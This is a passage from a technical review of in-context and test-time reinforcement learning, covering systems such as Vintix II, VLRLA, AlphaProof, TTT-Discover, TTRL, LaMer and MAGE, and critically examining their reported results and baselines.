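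Gibson and colleagues also point out that a network that identifies its task can predict well from a shorter sequence. It therefore adapts faster, as long as it was trained on that task.

These are all supervised problems, in which the network is given its data rather than having to find it, and is shown the correct answer after every prediction in training. The numerical thresholds can't be transferred to reinforcement learning. The agents in Alchemy did not learn to infer the rules from reward alone, although they trained on up to 167,424 chemistries, while Algorithm Distillation generalised in the key-and-door task from fewer than 2,000 tasks. The competition between recognising the training tasks and learning a general procedure may still carry over. If recognition is easier to learn, agents will tend to learn it first.

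### Temporal-difference learning in a forward pass

A transformer with fixed weights can in principle run a reinforcement learning algorithm. One example is temporal-difference learning, which estimates how much reward will follow each state. It updates the estimate for a state by moving it towards the reward just received plus the estimate for the next state. Jiuqi Wang, Ethan Blaser and colleagues (2024) proved in *Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning* that, with suitable weights, each layer of a simplified transformer performs one such update.

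The reason is visible in the formula. Let a list of features $x(s)$ describe each state, and let the estimated value be $v(s)=u\cdot x(s)$ for some vector $u$. For each of $n$ steps in the context, from $s_i$ to $s_i'$ with reward $r_i$, the error of the current estimate is

$$\delta_i=r_i+\gamma v(s_i')-v(s_i)$$

One round of temporal-difference learning with step size $\alpha$ then changes the value of any state $s$ by

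$$\frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\delta_i\;x(s_i)\cdot x(s)$$

This is a sum over the context, with each past step counted in proportion to its similarity to the state in question, and an attention layer can compute such sums. The vector $u$ never has to exist as a set of weights, because the activations can carry the values and errors from layer to layer.

Suppose a corridor leads from A to B to a reward, all value estimates start at zero, and each state has its own feature. The first layer raises the estimate for B because the step from B earned the reward. The second layer then raises the estimate for A because A leads to B. With one update per layer, two layers can raise the estimates only for states within two steps of the reward, so depth limits how much learning fits into one forward pass.

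The theorem covers judging how good a given policy is, using attention without the usual normalisation. It doesn't cover choosing actions or exploring. It shows that a network with fixed weights can do more than recognise tasks, but it doesn't establish what Algorithm Distillation or DPT networks compute.

### More varied tasks, slower adaptation

AnyMDP, a program presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, generates an extremely large number of tasks. Each is a Markov decision process whose transition and reward tables are filled in at random, with few regularities that an agent could exploit. Transformers trained on enough of these tasks also adapted to kinds of tasks that were not in the training set. But this wider generalisation required more varied training and came with longer adaptation on each new task.

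A task with 10 states and 5 actions has 50 combinations of state and action. If an agent can't infer anything about one combination from the others, it has to try all 50 at least once to know the task. An agent that expects one of eight familiar tasks may need only three well-chosen yes-or-no observations. The slot-machine players with narrow and broad priors faced the same tradeoff, which matches the finding of Gibson and colleagues that identification needs less context.

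The first few episodes of a test may therefore favour the less general agent, so the AnyMDP researchers recommend weighting an agent's final performance more heavily than its first few attempts. This isn't always practical for a robot that can be allowed only a few failures.

### Ten domains in one network

Most of these experiments used small grids or toy prediction problems. *Vintix II* (Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues, 2026) scaled DPT up to 209 training tasks in ten domains, including robot hands, simulated driving, heating and cooling of buildings, and the physics puzzles of Kinetix. The transformer has 928 million weights and a window of 4,096 steps, and it learned from 710 million recorded steps.

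A skilled controller for each task, the demonstrator, generated the data. The researchers added varying amounts of noise to its actions so that the recordings also covered poor play, then labelled every state with the action the demonstrator would have chosen. In Kinetix, colours mark which shapes to touch and which to avoid, so the researchers removed them to keep the agent from recognising the goal on sight.

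Robot actions are continuous, which makes them harder to sample than moves from a short list. If a good driver might pass an obstacle on the left or the right, an action sampled from a single bell curve centred between those two options tends to steer the car into the obstacle. Vintix II uses flow matching, which transforms random noise step by step into an action and can represent both options.

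In the results below, a score of 0 matches random actions and a score of 1 matches the demonstrator. The agent started with an empty context, and each entry gives the lowest and highest scores among a domain's test tasks.

| Domain | What was new in the test | Lowest to highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial control | settings of 80 to 100 after training on 0 to 75 | 1.0 to 1.0 |
| MuJoCo bodies | altered gravity and viscosity | 0.8 to 1.0 |
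| MetaDrive (driving) | new road maps | 0.9 to 1.0 |
| CityLearn (energy use) | later months of the year | 0.8 to 0.8 |
| SinerGym (buildings) | mixed weather after hot and cool | −0.1 to 1.2 |
| ControlGym (physical systems) | three other systems | −4.5 to 1.0 |
| Kinetix | six other puzzles | 0.0 to 1.0 |
| Meta-World (robot arm) | five other tasks | 0.0 to 0.6 |
| HumEnv (humanoid) | three other poses or movements | 0.0 to 0.2 |
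| Bi-DexHands (two hands) | four other tasks | −1.3 to 0.3 |

The agent did well on variations but mostly failed on new tasks. Its success on variations is also weak evidence of learning, because on the training tasks of the MuJoCo and driving domains it performed near the demonstrator's level in its first episode. A ten percent change in gravity may have been too small to hurt a good policy's performance.

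With 2,500 steps of demonstrations in its context, the agent did much better on some new tasks. In Meta-World, its score rose from 0.2 to 0.9 for unlocking a door and from 0.1 to 1.0 for inserting an object by hand, but remained at zero for picking from a bin and closing a box. Among the two-handed tasks, its score on a kettle task rose from −1.0 to 0.0, only the level of random actions. Scores on the other three two-handed tasks and the humanoid tasks hardly changed. A demonstration of the test task removes most of the difficulty, because the agent no longer has to discover by trial and error what earns a reward.

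Some of the most informative failures were on training tasks. In five Meta-World training tasks, including pushing a coffee mug and inserting a peg, the agent scored about zero from an empty context and 1.0 with demonstrations. The goal positions were new, but the agent clearly had the skills. Without demonstrations, it could not work out how to use them. The same happened in SinerGym, where the agent scored 0.0 without demonstrations and 0.9 with them for a building in a cool September.

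Polubarov and colleagues also conclude that such agents exploit information well but explore poorly. One reason may be that the agents draw a new guess at every step, which made the corridor agent dither. To test one prediction of posterior sampling directly, the researchers gave the agent between 0 and 500 steps of demonstrations and sampled 100 actions for the same observation. The actions varied less as the context grew, which is consistent with posterior sampling, but the same would happen with an agent that only recognises tasks.

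With demonstrations, Vintix II beat its predecessor Vintix, which used Algorithm Distillation, by 63 percentage points on the new Meta-World tasks. Vintix II also had 3.2 times as much data, so this result doesn't settle which method is better. Its training data still contains fewer steps than the model has weights, while large language models usually have much more data relative to their size. Vintix II also can't work in a new domain, because each format of observations and actions has its own input and output layers. One of the two-handed test tasks had a format absent from training, so the researchers had to score it as zero.

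### A robot arm with a memory for rewards

In *VLRLA* (October 2026), Shi, Tang and colleagues applied Algorithm Distillation to vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They kept an existing model, π0.5, frozen and added a small transformer with a memory. This transformer receives past observations, actions and rewards, and adjusts the internal signals that the frozen model uses to produce movements.

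The learning histories came from fine-tuning π0.5 with PPO on six simulated tasks. Each run had 25 rounds of about 1,000 attempts. Unlike in the dark rooms, the scene changed between attempts, so the agent could not succeed by repeating a route. Shi and colleagues tested the agent on these six tasks and six others, with 128 random scenes per task.

| Average success | π0.5 | GRPO | RoboTTT | VLRLA |
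|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six seen tasks | 48.6% | 59.2% | 57.8% | 66.2% |
| Six unseen tasks | 53.3% | 60.8% | 58.6% | 60.6% |
| All twelve | 50.9% | 60.0% | 58.2% | 63.4% |

VLRLA improved on π0.5 by 17.6 percentage points on the seen tasks and 7.3 on the unseen ones. It outperformed π0.5 on all twelve tasks and had a higher overall average than GRPO, which changes the model's weights.

This comparison can't establish an advantage for in-context adaptation, because Shi and colleagues do not specify which tasks GRPO trained on or how many attempts it had. If GRPO practised on each of the unseen tasks, then VLRLA matched it there without any weight updates, which would be impressive. If GRPO trained only on the six seen tasks, then it had no way to adapt to the others and still did as well as VLRLA, so the gain on unseen tasks could be ordinary transfer of skill, which needs no memory.

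VLRLA's lead over GRPO also comes from a single task, handing over a microphone. VLRLA succeeded in 78.9 percent of attempts at this task and GRPO in 32.8 percent, less than the 38.3 percent of the model GRPO started from. Without this task, GRPO is slightly ahead, with 64.5 percent against 63.6 on the seen tasks and 62.5 percent against 61.9 on all remaining tasks combined.

RoboTTT is a cleaner comparison because it also has a memory and trained on the same histories as VLRLA, but without the rewards. VLRLA scores 8.4 points higher on the seen tasks, which suggests that rewards help, although the two networks also differ in design. On the unseen tasks, its lead is only 2.0 points, about what chance could produce with this many attempts.

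Shi and colleagues tested the memory itself in a simpler version of the agent. When they erased it, success fell to almost zero. This suggests that erasing the memory also disrupted ordinary control, since similar agents succeeded in more than half of their attempts at the start. A better test reused the first episode's history in every later episode. Success rose once and then stayed flat, whereas it kept rising when the history could grow. Loading the memory from one run into another run of the same task in a different scene raised the starting success from about 55 to 70 percent in one task and from 65 to 85 percent in another.

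The researchers asked a real robot arm to put an apple, a starfruit or a grape in a bowl or on a plate. People produced the training histories by taking over a growing share of each successive attempt, until the last ones were almost entirely demonstrations. Over four successive episodes, the agent's successes rose from 19 to 28 out of 45 runs, compared with 21 for π0.5. With so few runs, chance could account for part of the rise. The agent also beat π0.5 with a red pepper and a metal pot, neither of which was in its training data, though the task was still to pick something up and put it in a container.

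The robot used reward most clearly in a test with a green and a yellow plate. The instruction was to put a power adapter "into the plate", and only the reward showed which plate was correct. The success rate rose clearly after the first episode. For training, the researchers had built pairs of histories that began with the same attempt, rewarded in one history but not in the other. Each history then continued with the plate that the reward or its absence implied. The robot therefore had to choose between two tasks it had practised, and a single reward was enough to identify the right one.

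## Training on a single hard problem: AlphaProof and later systems

The robot with two plates needed only one reward because it had already practised both tasks. Recognising a new olympiad problem as a familiar type is rarely enough to solve it. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that proves mathematical statements, adapts its weights to such problems. It can train for several days on one problem, using variants that it generates itself.

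### Variants of the target theorem

AlphaProof writes its proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a program can check every step. A language model proposes steps, and AlphaZero, the algorithm DeepMind used for Go and chess, searches through combinations of them. Each proof Lean accepts reinforces the model. The team trained AlphaProof this way for weeks on millions of problems, as Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) explains.

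For a hard target theorem, AlphaProof runs the same loop on a narrower set of problems. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), it generates many variants of the theorem and trains only on these and the target itself. Rute (2024), in a forum for Lean users, relays examples from a podcast with DeepMind's Pushmeet Kohli. The system might try to prove the statement only for even numbers, only for rational numbers, or only for numbers below some bound. A variant may be false, but AlphaProof's training also included disproving statements.

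To see why this helps, suppose a proof needs six ideas, and the model finds each with probability 0.1, independently of the others. Only one attempt in a million succeeds, and until one does, the policy gradient has nothing to reinforce. MAML failed on the circle with sparse reward for the same reason. But if a variant needs only two of the ideas, one attempt in a hundred succeeds, which is frequent enough to learn from. If practice on three such variants raises the chance of finding each of the six ideas to 0.9, the model proves the target in 53 percent of attempts ($0.9^6$).

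The variants don't have to teach all six ideas. If they teach only four, the success rate on the target is about 0.7 percent, and training on the target itself can then teach the other two. If they share no ideas with the target, the success rate stays at one in a million, however many variants the model solves.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, people translated the problems into formal mathematical language by hand. AlphaProof trained on variations of these problems during the contest and solved three, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. Some problems asked for an answer, such as all pairs of numbers with a certain property, as well as a proof. For these, the language model Gemini 1.5 Pro suggested hundreds of answers and found the right one every time, according to the AlphaProof paper, as quoted in the online thread *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)*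 (Wieser, 2025).

A separate geometry system solved a fourth problem, and together it and AlphaProof scored 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. They took up to three days on a problem, while the contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues described AlphaProof's method in *Nature* in 2025. According to Nature Asia (2025), they acknowledge limitations on other kinds of difficult problem.

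Training on a single problem takes a lot of compute. *NanoProof* (2026), which compares the compute used by several provers, puts AlphaProof's main reinforcement learning at 80,000 TPU-days and its test-time training at 500 TPU-days per problem, or about 167 chips running for three days. At that rate, a benchmark of 244 problems would take 122,000 TPU-days, more than the main training took.

The olympiad result doesn't show how much the extra training contributed, because DeepMind's announcement doesn't give results for an equally long search with fixed weights. Later work on other problems includes this comparison.

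### Training on the target itself

In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) train a language model on a single problem without any variants. Their method, TTT-Discover, needs a reward that varies continuously, such as a program's speed, because a yes-or-no reward like a proof checker's doesn't distinguish better failed attempts from worse ones. A program that runs in 4,000 microseconds earns more than one that takes 5,000, so the model can learn from its attempts long before any of them beats the record.

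The model is gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. In each round it writes 512 solutions, and one gradient step then changes a small set of weights added to the network. Fifty rounds produce 25,600 attempts and cost about $500.

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes the average reward, but here only the best solution matters. Yuksekgonul and colleagues therefore maximize

$$J_\beta(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{s}\Bigl[\log\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s)}\bigl[e^{\beta R(s,a)}\bigr]\Bigr]$$

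where $s$ is the solution an attempt starts from, $a$ is what the model writes and $R$ is the reward. The larger $\beta$ is, the more the best attempts count. Compare a safe policy that always earns 1 with a risky one that earns 5 in one attempt out of ten and otherwise nothing. The safe policy has the higher average, 1 against 0.5. With $\beta=2$, however, the objective is 2 for the safe policy and about 7.7 for the risky one. A fixed $\beta$ did not work well across problems, so the method adjusts it for each starting solution.

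TTT-Discover also saves earlier solutions and puts one into the prompt as the starting point for each new attempt. It gives priority to solutions that scored well or led to better ones, with a bonus for those it has rarely tried. These starting points help in a similar way to AlphaProof's variants, since a better program is easier to find from a fairly good one. Because they are in the prompt, the method adapts through the model's context as well as by changing its weights.

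To separate the two, Yuksekgonul and colleagues switched off parts of the method in a competition to write the fastest program for a matrix operation on a graphics processor. Every version had the same number of attempts. The best human entry took 1,371 microseconds.

| Weights | Earlier solutions in the prompt | Best running time (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | no | 5,352 |
| Trained on average reward | no | 5,329 |
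| Trained with the new objective | no | 5,274 |
| Fixed | yes | 2,061 |
| Trained on average reward | yes | 1,986 |
| Trained with the new objective | yes | 1,203 |

Training alone achieved almost nothing here. Reusing solutions with fixed weights cut the running time by 61 percent, and adding training with the new objective cut it by another 42 percent. Only the combination beat the best human. All versions made the same number of attempts, but those that trained used more computation because of the gradient steps. Yuksekgonul and colleagues also note that more tuning might have improved the weaker versions.

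On the other problems, the fixed-weight baseline usually made 25,600 independent attempts, which the table suggests is a weak baseline. TTT-Discover beat it every time, but by very different margins. One problem, which Paul Erdős posed in 1955, is to find the lowest possible upper bound on a constant. The previous record was 0.380924. Independent attempts with fixed weights lowered it to 0.380906, and TTT-Discover reached 0.380876. On one dataset in a task on removing noise from genetic data, TTT-Discover scored 0.71, while OpenEvolve, which reuses earlier solutions but keeps the weights fixed, scored 0.70. TTT-Discover set no record on a second mathematical inequality or in a second programming competition.

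A reward computed by a program is reliable only for what the program measures. The organisers of the matrix competition confirmed that the winning program met the rules, but warned that its reduced numerical precision could cause instability in full workloads. Eric Sun, a biologist who reviewed the noise-removal result, warned that better scores on such metrics may not lead to new biological insights.

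### Practice problems from a library

An agent can also practice on existing problems. In *Learning on the Job*, Hübotter, Diaz-Bone and colleagues (2025) collected about 265,000 tasks in mathematics, programming and general reasoning, all with automatically checkable answers. The method uses the target questions, but not their answers, to select the tasks that should be most informative about those questions. It compares the language model's internal representations of the tasks and the target questions, and balances similarity to the targets against variety. The model then trains on the selected tasks with GRPO.

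In the main experiments, the targets were whole benchmarks and the model practised on 1,000 tasks. The table shows how often Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, solved a problem in a single attempt. AIME is a mathematics competition for high-school students, and CodeElo is a set of programming problems.

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | CodeElo |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.7% | 23.3% | 13.7% |
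| 1,000 random tasks | 41.7% | 38.3% | 22.7% |
| 1,000 selected tasks | 50.8% | 41.7% | 29.3% |

Most of the gain came from practice of any kind, and selecting the tasks added less. With a newer model, training on random tasks did slightly better on AIME 2025 than training on selected ones, at 47.5 percent against 45.8. Hübotter and colleagues also trained a separate copy of the model for each of the 30 AIME 2025 questions, which worked better than training one copy for all 30. But on science questions, separate training for biology, physics and chemistry made no difference.

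Some of the improvement could come from learning to write answers that the checking program can read. Suppose a model scores 20 percent before training, and only 60 percent of its answers are readable. If its unreadable answers are correct no more often than its readable ones, its reasoning is correct at most a third of the time ($0.2/0.6$). If it scores 50 percent after training, its reasoning has improved by at least about 17 percentage points. Hübotter and colleagues still found a substantial gain by this measure.

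They also compared training with giving the original model more attempts. On AIME 2025, the original model solved 40 percent of the questions in at least one of eight attempts, about the same as the trained model solved in a single attempt. With eight attempts, the trained model solved 62 percent. A single attempt by the trained model also beat a majority vote over 64 attempts by the original on mathematics and science. But training involved practising 1,000 tasks twice, with 16 attempts each time. That is 32,000 attempts, the equivalent of more than 1,000 for every AIME question. The original model never had that many attempts, so these results show that training raised the model's ability, but not that it was the best use of the computation.

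A model with fixed weights can also use more computation by reasoning for longer in its context. The trained model, limited to about 8,000 tokens (pieces of words) per answer, did nearly as well in several areas as the same model with fixed weights and 30,000 tokens. On one set of mathematics problems it did better, scoring 85 percent compared with 77 percent. Training could therefore partly replace long reasoning about each question.

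### When the reward is a vote

Both approaches depend on a program that can score an attempt. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does not need one. The model answers each test question 64 times, and the most common answer is treated as correct. Attempts that match it earn a reward of 1, the others earn 0, and the model trains on these rewards.

This raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on AIME 2024 from 12.9 to 40.2 percent. However, a vote over 64 attempts with the original weights was already right on about 37 percent of the questions, so on this test the model mostly learned to do in one attempt what it could previously do in 64. But on another set of competition problems, a smaller model's average score after training was more than 20 points above what it had scored before training by voting over 16 attempts. Zuo and colleagues attribute this to a feedback loop, in which a better model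 produces better votes to learn from.

They also explain why training works despite so many wrong votes. At the start of training on AIME 2024, only 37 percent of the winning answers were correct, but 92 percent of the individual rewards were correct. The model's mistakes were so scattered that most wrong attempts differed from the winning answer even when it was also wrong, so they correctly received no reward.

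A high reward accuracy, such as the 92 percent, does not guarantee that an update favors the right answer. Suppose 11 of 64 attempts agree on a wrong answer, 5 are right, and the other 48 give various other wrong answers. Only those 48 receive the correct reward, so reward accuracy is 75 percent. But GRPO gives each of the 11 an advantage of about 2.2 and every other attempt, including the 5 right ones, about −0.46. The update therefore makes the common wrong answer more likely and the right answer less likely.

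The next vote then starts from the new probabilities. If a model gives a wrong answer 45 percent of the time and the right one 40 percent, the wrong answer wins a vote of 64 about two times in three. Once training has moved the shares to 60 and 30 percent, the wrong answer wins more than 99 percent of votes, and further rounds strengthen it. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates this cycle and uses external tools to verify answers, which can correct a false majority. The same process helps the model when the right answer starts slightly ahead. Voting therefore reinforces whichever answer the model already tends to give, whereas Lean would reject a false proof even if all 64 attempts produced it.

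One remedy, proposed in *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026), is to reward an answer only when agreement is strong and to use negative labels to rule out others. This helps when votes are close, but not when most attempts share a mistake. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this can happen on complex problems. The results of Zuo and colleagues fit this concern. When they trained a small model separately on five difficulty levels, it gained 45 points on the easiest questions and 17 on the hardest. On graduate-level science questions, Qwen2.5-Math-7B got slightly worse.

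Hübotter and colleagues compared voting with their selected practice tasks. For Qwen3-8B, the practice tasks gave higher scores, 59.2 percent against 52.6 in mathematics and 58.4 against 51.1 in science. For the newer model, whose votes were presumably more often right, voting gave the higher score in mathematics, 69.5 percent against 64.8. The researchers suspect that this model had little left to learn from their fixed library. Voting also requires answers that a program can compare, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters, so they could not use it for programming.

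### What remains after training

TTT-Discover keeps the best solution from any of its 50 rounds, and the weights are not needed afterward. The final model can even be poor on average, as long as one attempt set a record. Similarly, AlphaProof produces a proof, which Lean can check without the network that found it. A solution can also be useful beyond the problem it was found for. The matrix program was timed on only one type of graphics processor during training, but it was also the fastest on three others.

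Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, note that methods of this kind mainly train for one task, or for a fixed set known in advance, and then reset the model to its original weights. Hübotter and colleagues' results give a good reason to reset, since their specialised models did far worse on tasks unrelated to their targets. But when Zuo and colleagues trained their model on one benchmark, its scores on the others improved. Resetting protects the general model, but the next hard problem then needs its own days of training or thousands of attempts, even if it resembles the last one. Some language agents instead keep updating the same weights over a stream of different tasks.

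## Language agents trained to learn from their own failed attempts

AlphaProof and TTT-Discover can work for days or make thousands of attempts on one problem. A language agent that shops on a website may get only two or three attempts, too few for gradient steps to help much. LaMer (Jiang et al., December 2025) trains a language model to use those few attempts well. The method builds on RL², with text in place of the hidden state.

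### Credit for an attempt that fails

LaMer gives the agent up to three attempts at each training task. Every attempt starts from the same state, and the series ends as soon as one succeeds. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives a failed attempt no credit for what it reveals. In LaMer, the return of an action at step $t$ of attempt $n$ also includes the attempts that follow:

$$G_t^{(n)}=g_t^{(n)}+\sum_{m=n+1}^{N}\gamma_{\text{traj}}^{\,m-n}\,g_0^{(m)}$$

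Here $g_t^{(n)}$ is the discounted return from the rest of the same attempt, which is all that ordinary training counts. $g_0^{(m)}$ is the whole return of a later attempt $m$, and $N=3$ is the number of attempts. The second discount factor, $\gamma_{\text{traj}}$, sets the weight given to later attempts and was usually 0.6. If a success earns 10 points and we ignore discounting within attempts, each action in a failed first attempt is credited with 6 points when the second attempt succeeds and 3.6 when only the third does.

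Suppose one strategy always tries to solve the task directly and succeeds in 30 percent of attempts, regardless of earlier failures. Another uses the first attempt to test its guesses, and succeeds 10 percent of the time on that attempt but 80 percent of the time on later ones. Each success is worth 10 points. Ordinary training favors the direct strategy, which averages 3 points to the testing strategy's 1. With LaMer's return, the direct strategy averages about 4.8 points and the testing strategy about 5.8. If $\gamma_{\text{traj}}$ were 0.2, the direct strategy would again score higher, by 3.5 to 2.5.

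### A note to the next attempt

In the method's inner loop, a model that fails is told that it did not complete the task and asked to identify its mistakes and write a short, improved plan. This *reflection* is added to the prompt for the next attempt, by default along with a record of the earlier attempts.

Reflexion, an earlier method, uses such notes without training the model to write them. With the untrained Qwen3-4B, which has 4 billion weights, Reflexion solved about as many tasks within three attempts as the model did without notes. LaMer also trains the model to write the notes, rewarding each one according to how well the next attempt goes.

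For each task, ordinary training sampled 24 independent attempts, while LaMer sampled eight series of three attempts. Both methods used the same number of attempts per weight update, but LaMer took about twice as long because the attempts in a series can't run in parallel.

### Results over three attempts

Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on several kinds of task. In Sokoban, the agent pushes two boxes onto targets on a small, fully visible board. In MineSweeper, it must open all the safe cells of a board with three hidden mines. In Webshop, it looks for a product that fits a written request. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved within one, two and three attempts. The ordinary agent, the strongest of the four they trained, uses GiGPO, a relative of GRPO.

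| Task and training | 1 attempt | 2 attempts | 3 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, ordinary | 41.6 | 43.6 | 44.1 |
| Sokoban, LaMer | 42.4 | 52.0 | 55.9 |
| MineSweeper, ordinary | 52.0 | 54.9 | 55.1 |
| MineSweeper, LaMer | 44.1 | 66.4 | 74.4 |
| Webshop, ordinary | 73.4 | 74.6 | 75.2 |
| Webshop, LaMer | 67.8 | 84.4 | 89.1 |

On MineSweeper and Webshop, LaMer did worse than the ordinary agent on the first attempt but better on the second. It solved 40 percent of the MineSweeper boards it had first failed, while the ordinary agent solved 6 percent of its own failures. On Sokoban these figures were 17 and 3 percent. A failed attempt at MineSweeper is especially informative because the board restarts from the same state, so an agent that hit a mine now knows where that mine is. Giving more weight to rewards from later attempts also helped most in this game, where a $\gamma_{\text{traj}}$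 of 0.9 worked better than 0.6.

The comparison in the table favours LaMer, because the ordinary agent also had three attempts but had no access to its earlier ones. In an appendix, Jiang and colleagues gave the ordinary agent the same kind of memory. Its success rate within three attempts rose to 47.9 percent on Sokoban and 60.4 percent on MineSweeper, and fell slightly to 74.0 percent on Webshop. This gives a fairer estimate of LaMer's lead, at 8, 14 and 15 percentage points respectively, although the ordinary agent had not been trained with such notes in its prompt.

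Some of LaMer's remaining lead may come from making more varied attempts. Ordinary training made the agent repeat nearly the same sequence of actions on each attempt, whereas LaMer's agents varied their actions more. Three different attempts are more likely to include a success than three similar ones, even if the agent learns nothing in between. Wiping LaMer's memory between attempts would separate the effect of variety from the effect of learning, but the published comparisons don't include this test.

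Training across attempts can also make an agent better on its first attempt, before it has any failure to learn from. Llama 3.1 8B trained with LaMer solved 17.6 percent of Sokoban boards on the first attempt and 20.3 percent within three. With ordinary training, it solved 5.9 and 6.3 percent, so most of LaMer's lead was already present on the first attempt. On MineSweeper, however, the LaMer-trained model improved substantially with further attempts, from 47.7 to 65.6 percent.

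### Short notes or the full record

LaMer's default prompt contains both the reflections and the full record of earlier attempts. Jiang and colleagues also trained versions with only one of the two. These are the success rates within three attempts:

| Memory | Sokoban | MineSweeper | Webshop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full record only | 34.8% | 69.5% | 89.3% |
| Reflections only | 56.4% | 80.5% | 92.8% |
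| Both | 55.9% | 74.4% | 89.1% |

Reflections alone did best on all three tasks. Adding the record of what happened lowered the score on MineSweeper by 6 points. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a short note gives the model more focused guidance. A record of failed moves may also make a small model more likely to repeat them.

The notes can be useful even when their reasoning is poor. In a published MineSweeper example, the model recommends a cell because it is not next to any opened cell, then contradicts itself by citing the number on an opened cell next to it. The next attempt may depend more on the note's list of moves than on its explanation.

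### From heating to cooling

The tests so far used new boards and shopping requests of a familiar kind. To test a larger change, Jiang and colleagues used ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. They trained agents on four types of chore: moving an object, examining it under a lamp, cleaning it, and heating it. They left cooling an object and moving two objects out of training.

| Agent | Heating (trained) | Cooling (new) | Two objects (new) |
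|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, prompted | 44.8% | 42.8% | 21.2% |
| Ordinary training | 86.6% | 58.1% | 36.0% |
| LaMer | 89.5% | 81.0% | 50.2% |

LaMer gained almost as much on cooling as on heating, while ordinary training gained far less on cooling. But Jiang and colleagues do not state how many attempts these percentages are based on. Without the score for the first attempt, we can't tell how much of LaMer's advantage came from learning after a failure and how much from skills that already transferred.

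The new chores are also close to the old ones. Cooling a mug takes the same steps as heating it, but with a fridge instead of a microwave, and moving two objects means doing a familiar chore twice. The prompt states the goal in words and lists the actions currently allowed. Text pretraining supplies other useful knowledge, such as what a fridge does and where a mug might be, which is why the untrained model could already cool an object in 43 percent of cases. An XLand agent had no such knowledge and had to find out by trying what happens when a yellow sphere meets a black cube.

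With pretraining alone, the model solved only 1.4 percent of Webshop tasks on its first attempt, although its pretraining data presumably included a great deal about shopping. LaMer's agents did worse on boards with more boxes or mines than in training, but on the hardest boards they still outscored ordinarily trained agents by about 10 points in Sokoban and 5 in MineSweeper.

### Unfamiliar opponents

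In a game against another player, the hidden part of the task is how the opponent plays. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MAGE*, train Qwen3-4B over three successive games against one opponent, without telling it which of several it faces. In tic-tac-toe these include random players, players with a favourite pattern, and a search program. The agent writes reflections as in LaMer, but its reward for each game is the improvement over the previous one:

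$$\mathcal{R}_n=R(\tau_n)-R(\tau_{n-1})$$

For the first game, the previous reward counts as zero. Over three games, the sum reduces to $R(\tau_3)$, the reward of the last game, so losing the earlier ones does not lower the total. But MAGE also discounts later games by a factor of 0.6, so the earlier ones keep some influence.

MAGE reached 67.2 percent success against the search program it had trained against, compared with 60.2 percent for LaMer and 41.4 percent for ordinary training. Yang and colleagues then tested it against a stronger version of the program that they had not used in training. Its draw rate rose from 81.2 to 100 percent over successive games. This rise is weaker evidence of learning than it looks. Yang and colleagues usually count a success if at least one attempt so far has succeeded. If they did so here, an agent that drew 81.2 percent of its games and learned nothing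 would reach 99.3 percent after three games.

The paper also tests MAGE on Kuhn poker, a three-card game, against a nearly optimal opponent. MAGE's win rate was 50.8 percent, which the paper gives as the theoretical limit. A nearly optimal opponent has hardly any weakness to discover, so this result shows sound play more than adaptation. Even against the familiar poker opponents, MAGE scored 65.6 percent, compared with 64.8 percent for prompting alone.

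In the single-player game Sokoban, MAGE solved 77.3 percent of boards with two boxes, the number it had trained on, but only 46.1 percent of boards with three. When Yang and colleagues reran LaMer, it did worse than ordinary training on both Sokoban (68.8 against 71.9 percent) and Webshop (70.3 against 79.7 percent). Jiang and colleagues had switched off lengthy reasoning before each action, but Yang and colleagues left it on, which may have strengthened ordinary training. The benefit of training across attempts seems to depend on such details of the setup.

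### Unfamiliar frozen lakes

Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *RL + Transformer = A General-Purpose Problem Solver*, had earlier tried a language model on maps it could not see. In Frozen Lake, the player crosses a grid with hidden holes and earns a reward only at the goal. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on recorded play from 250 maps, three to five tiles wide, to predict the value of each move from everything in its context. They shuffled the recorded episodes, so the model had no improving player to copy, unlike in Algorithm Distillation.

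On 50 new maps of the same sizes, the agent at first reached the goal in about 10 percent of episodes, and its reward rose by about 900 percent over some 30 episodes. Part of this rise came from removing random moves. Rentschler and Roberts chose every move at random at the start and gave the model full control only after 20 episodes, because otherwise it settled into poor routes.

In a second test, which avoids this problem, the map changed without warning after 30 episodes, when the model was already in control. The reward dropped, then recovered almost fully. In another test, the model's context contained two crossing paths, one ending in a hole and the other at the goal. The model combined the correct halves in all five trials, so it was doing more than repeating a route it had seen.

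The agent also improved on larger maps, six or seven tiles wide, but had only limited success there. In most failures, even on the smaller maps, it avoided the holes but walked in loops and never found the goal. Its training rewarded reaching the goal in the current episode, not learning something useful for the next one. To address this, Rentschler and Roberts proposed a reward that counts future episodes, and LaMer introduced one eleven months later.

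### Games without instructions

Jiang and colleagues' agents read the rules of each game in the prompt, but ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark released in March 2026, gives no rules and no goal. The agent receives a grid of coloured cells and a list of allowed actions, and has to work out what the actions do and what counts as winning. As Zeng, Wang and colleagues explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, the score depends on how many actions the agent needs compared with people who are new to the game. A score of 100 percent means the agent completed every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline.

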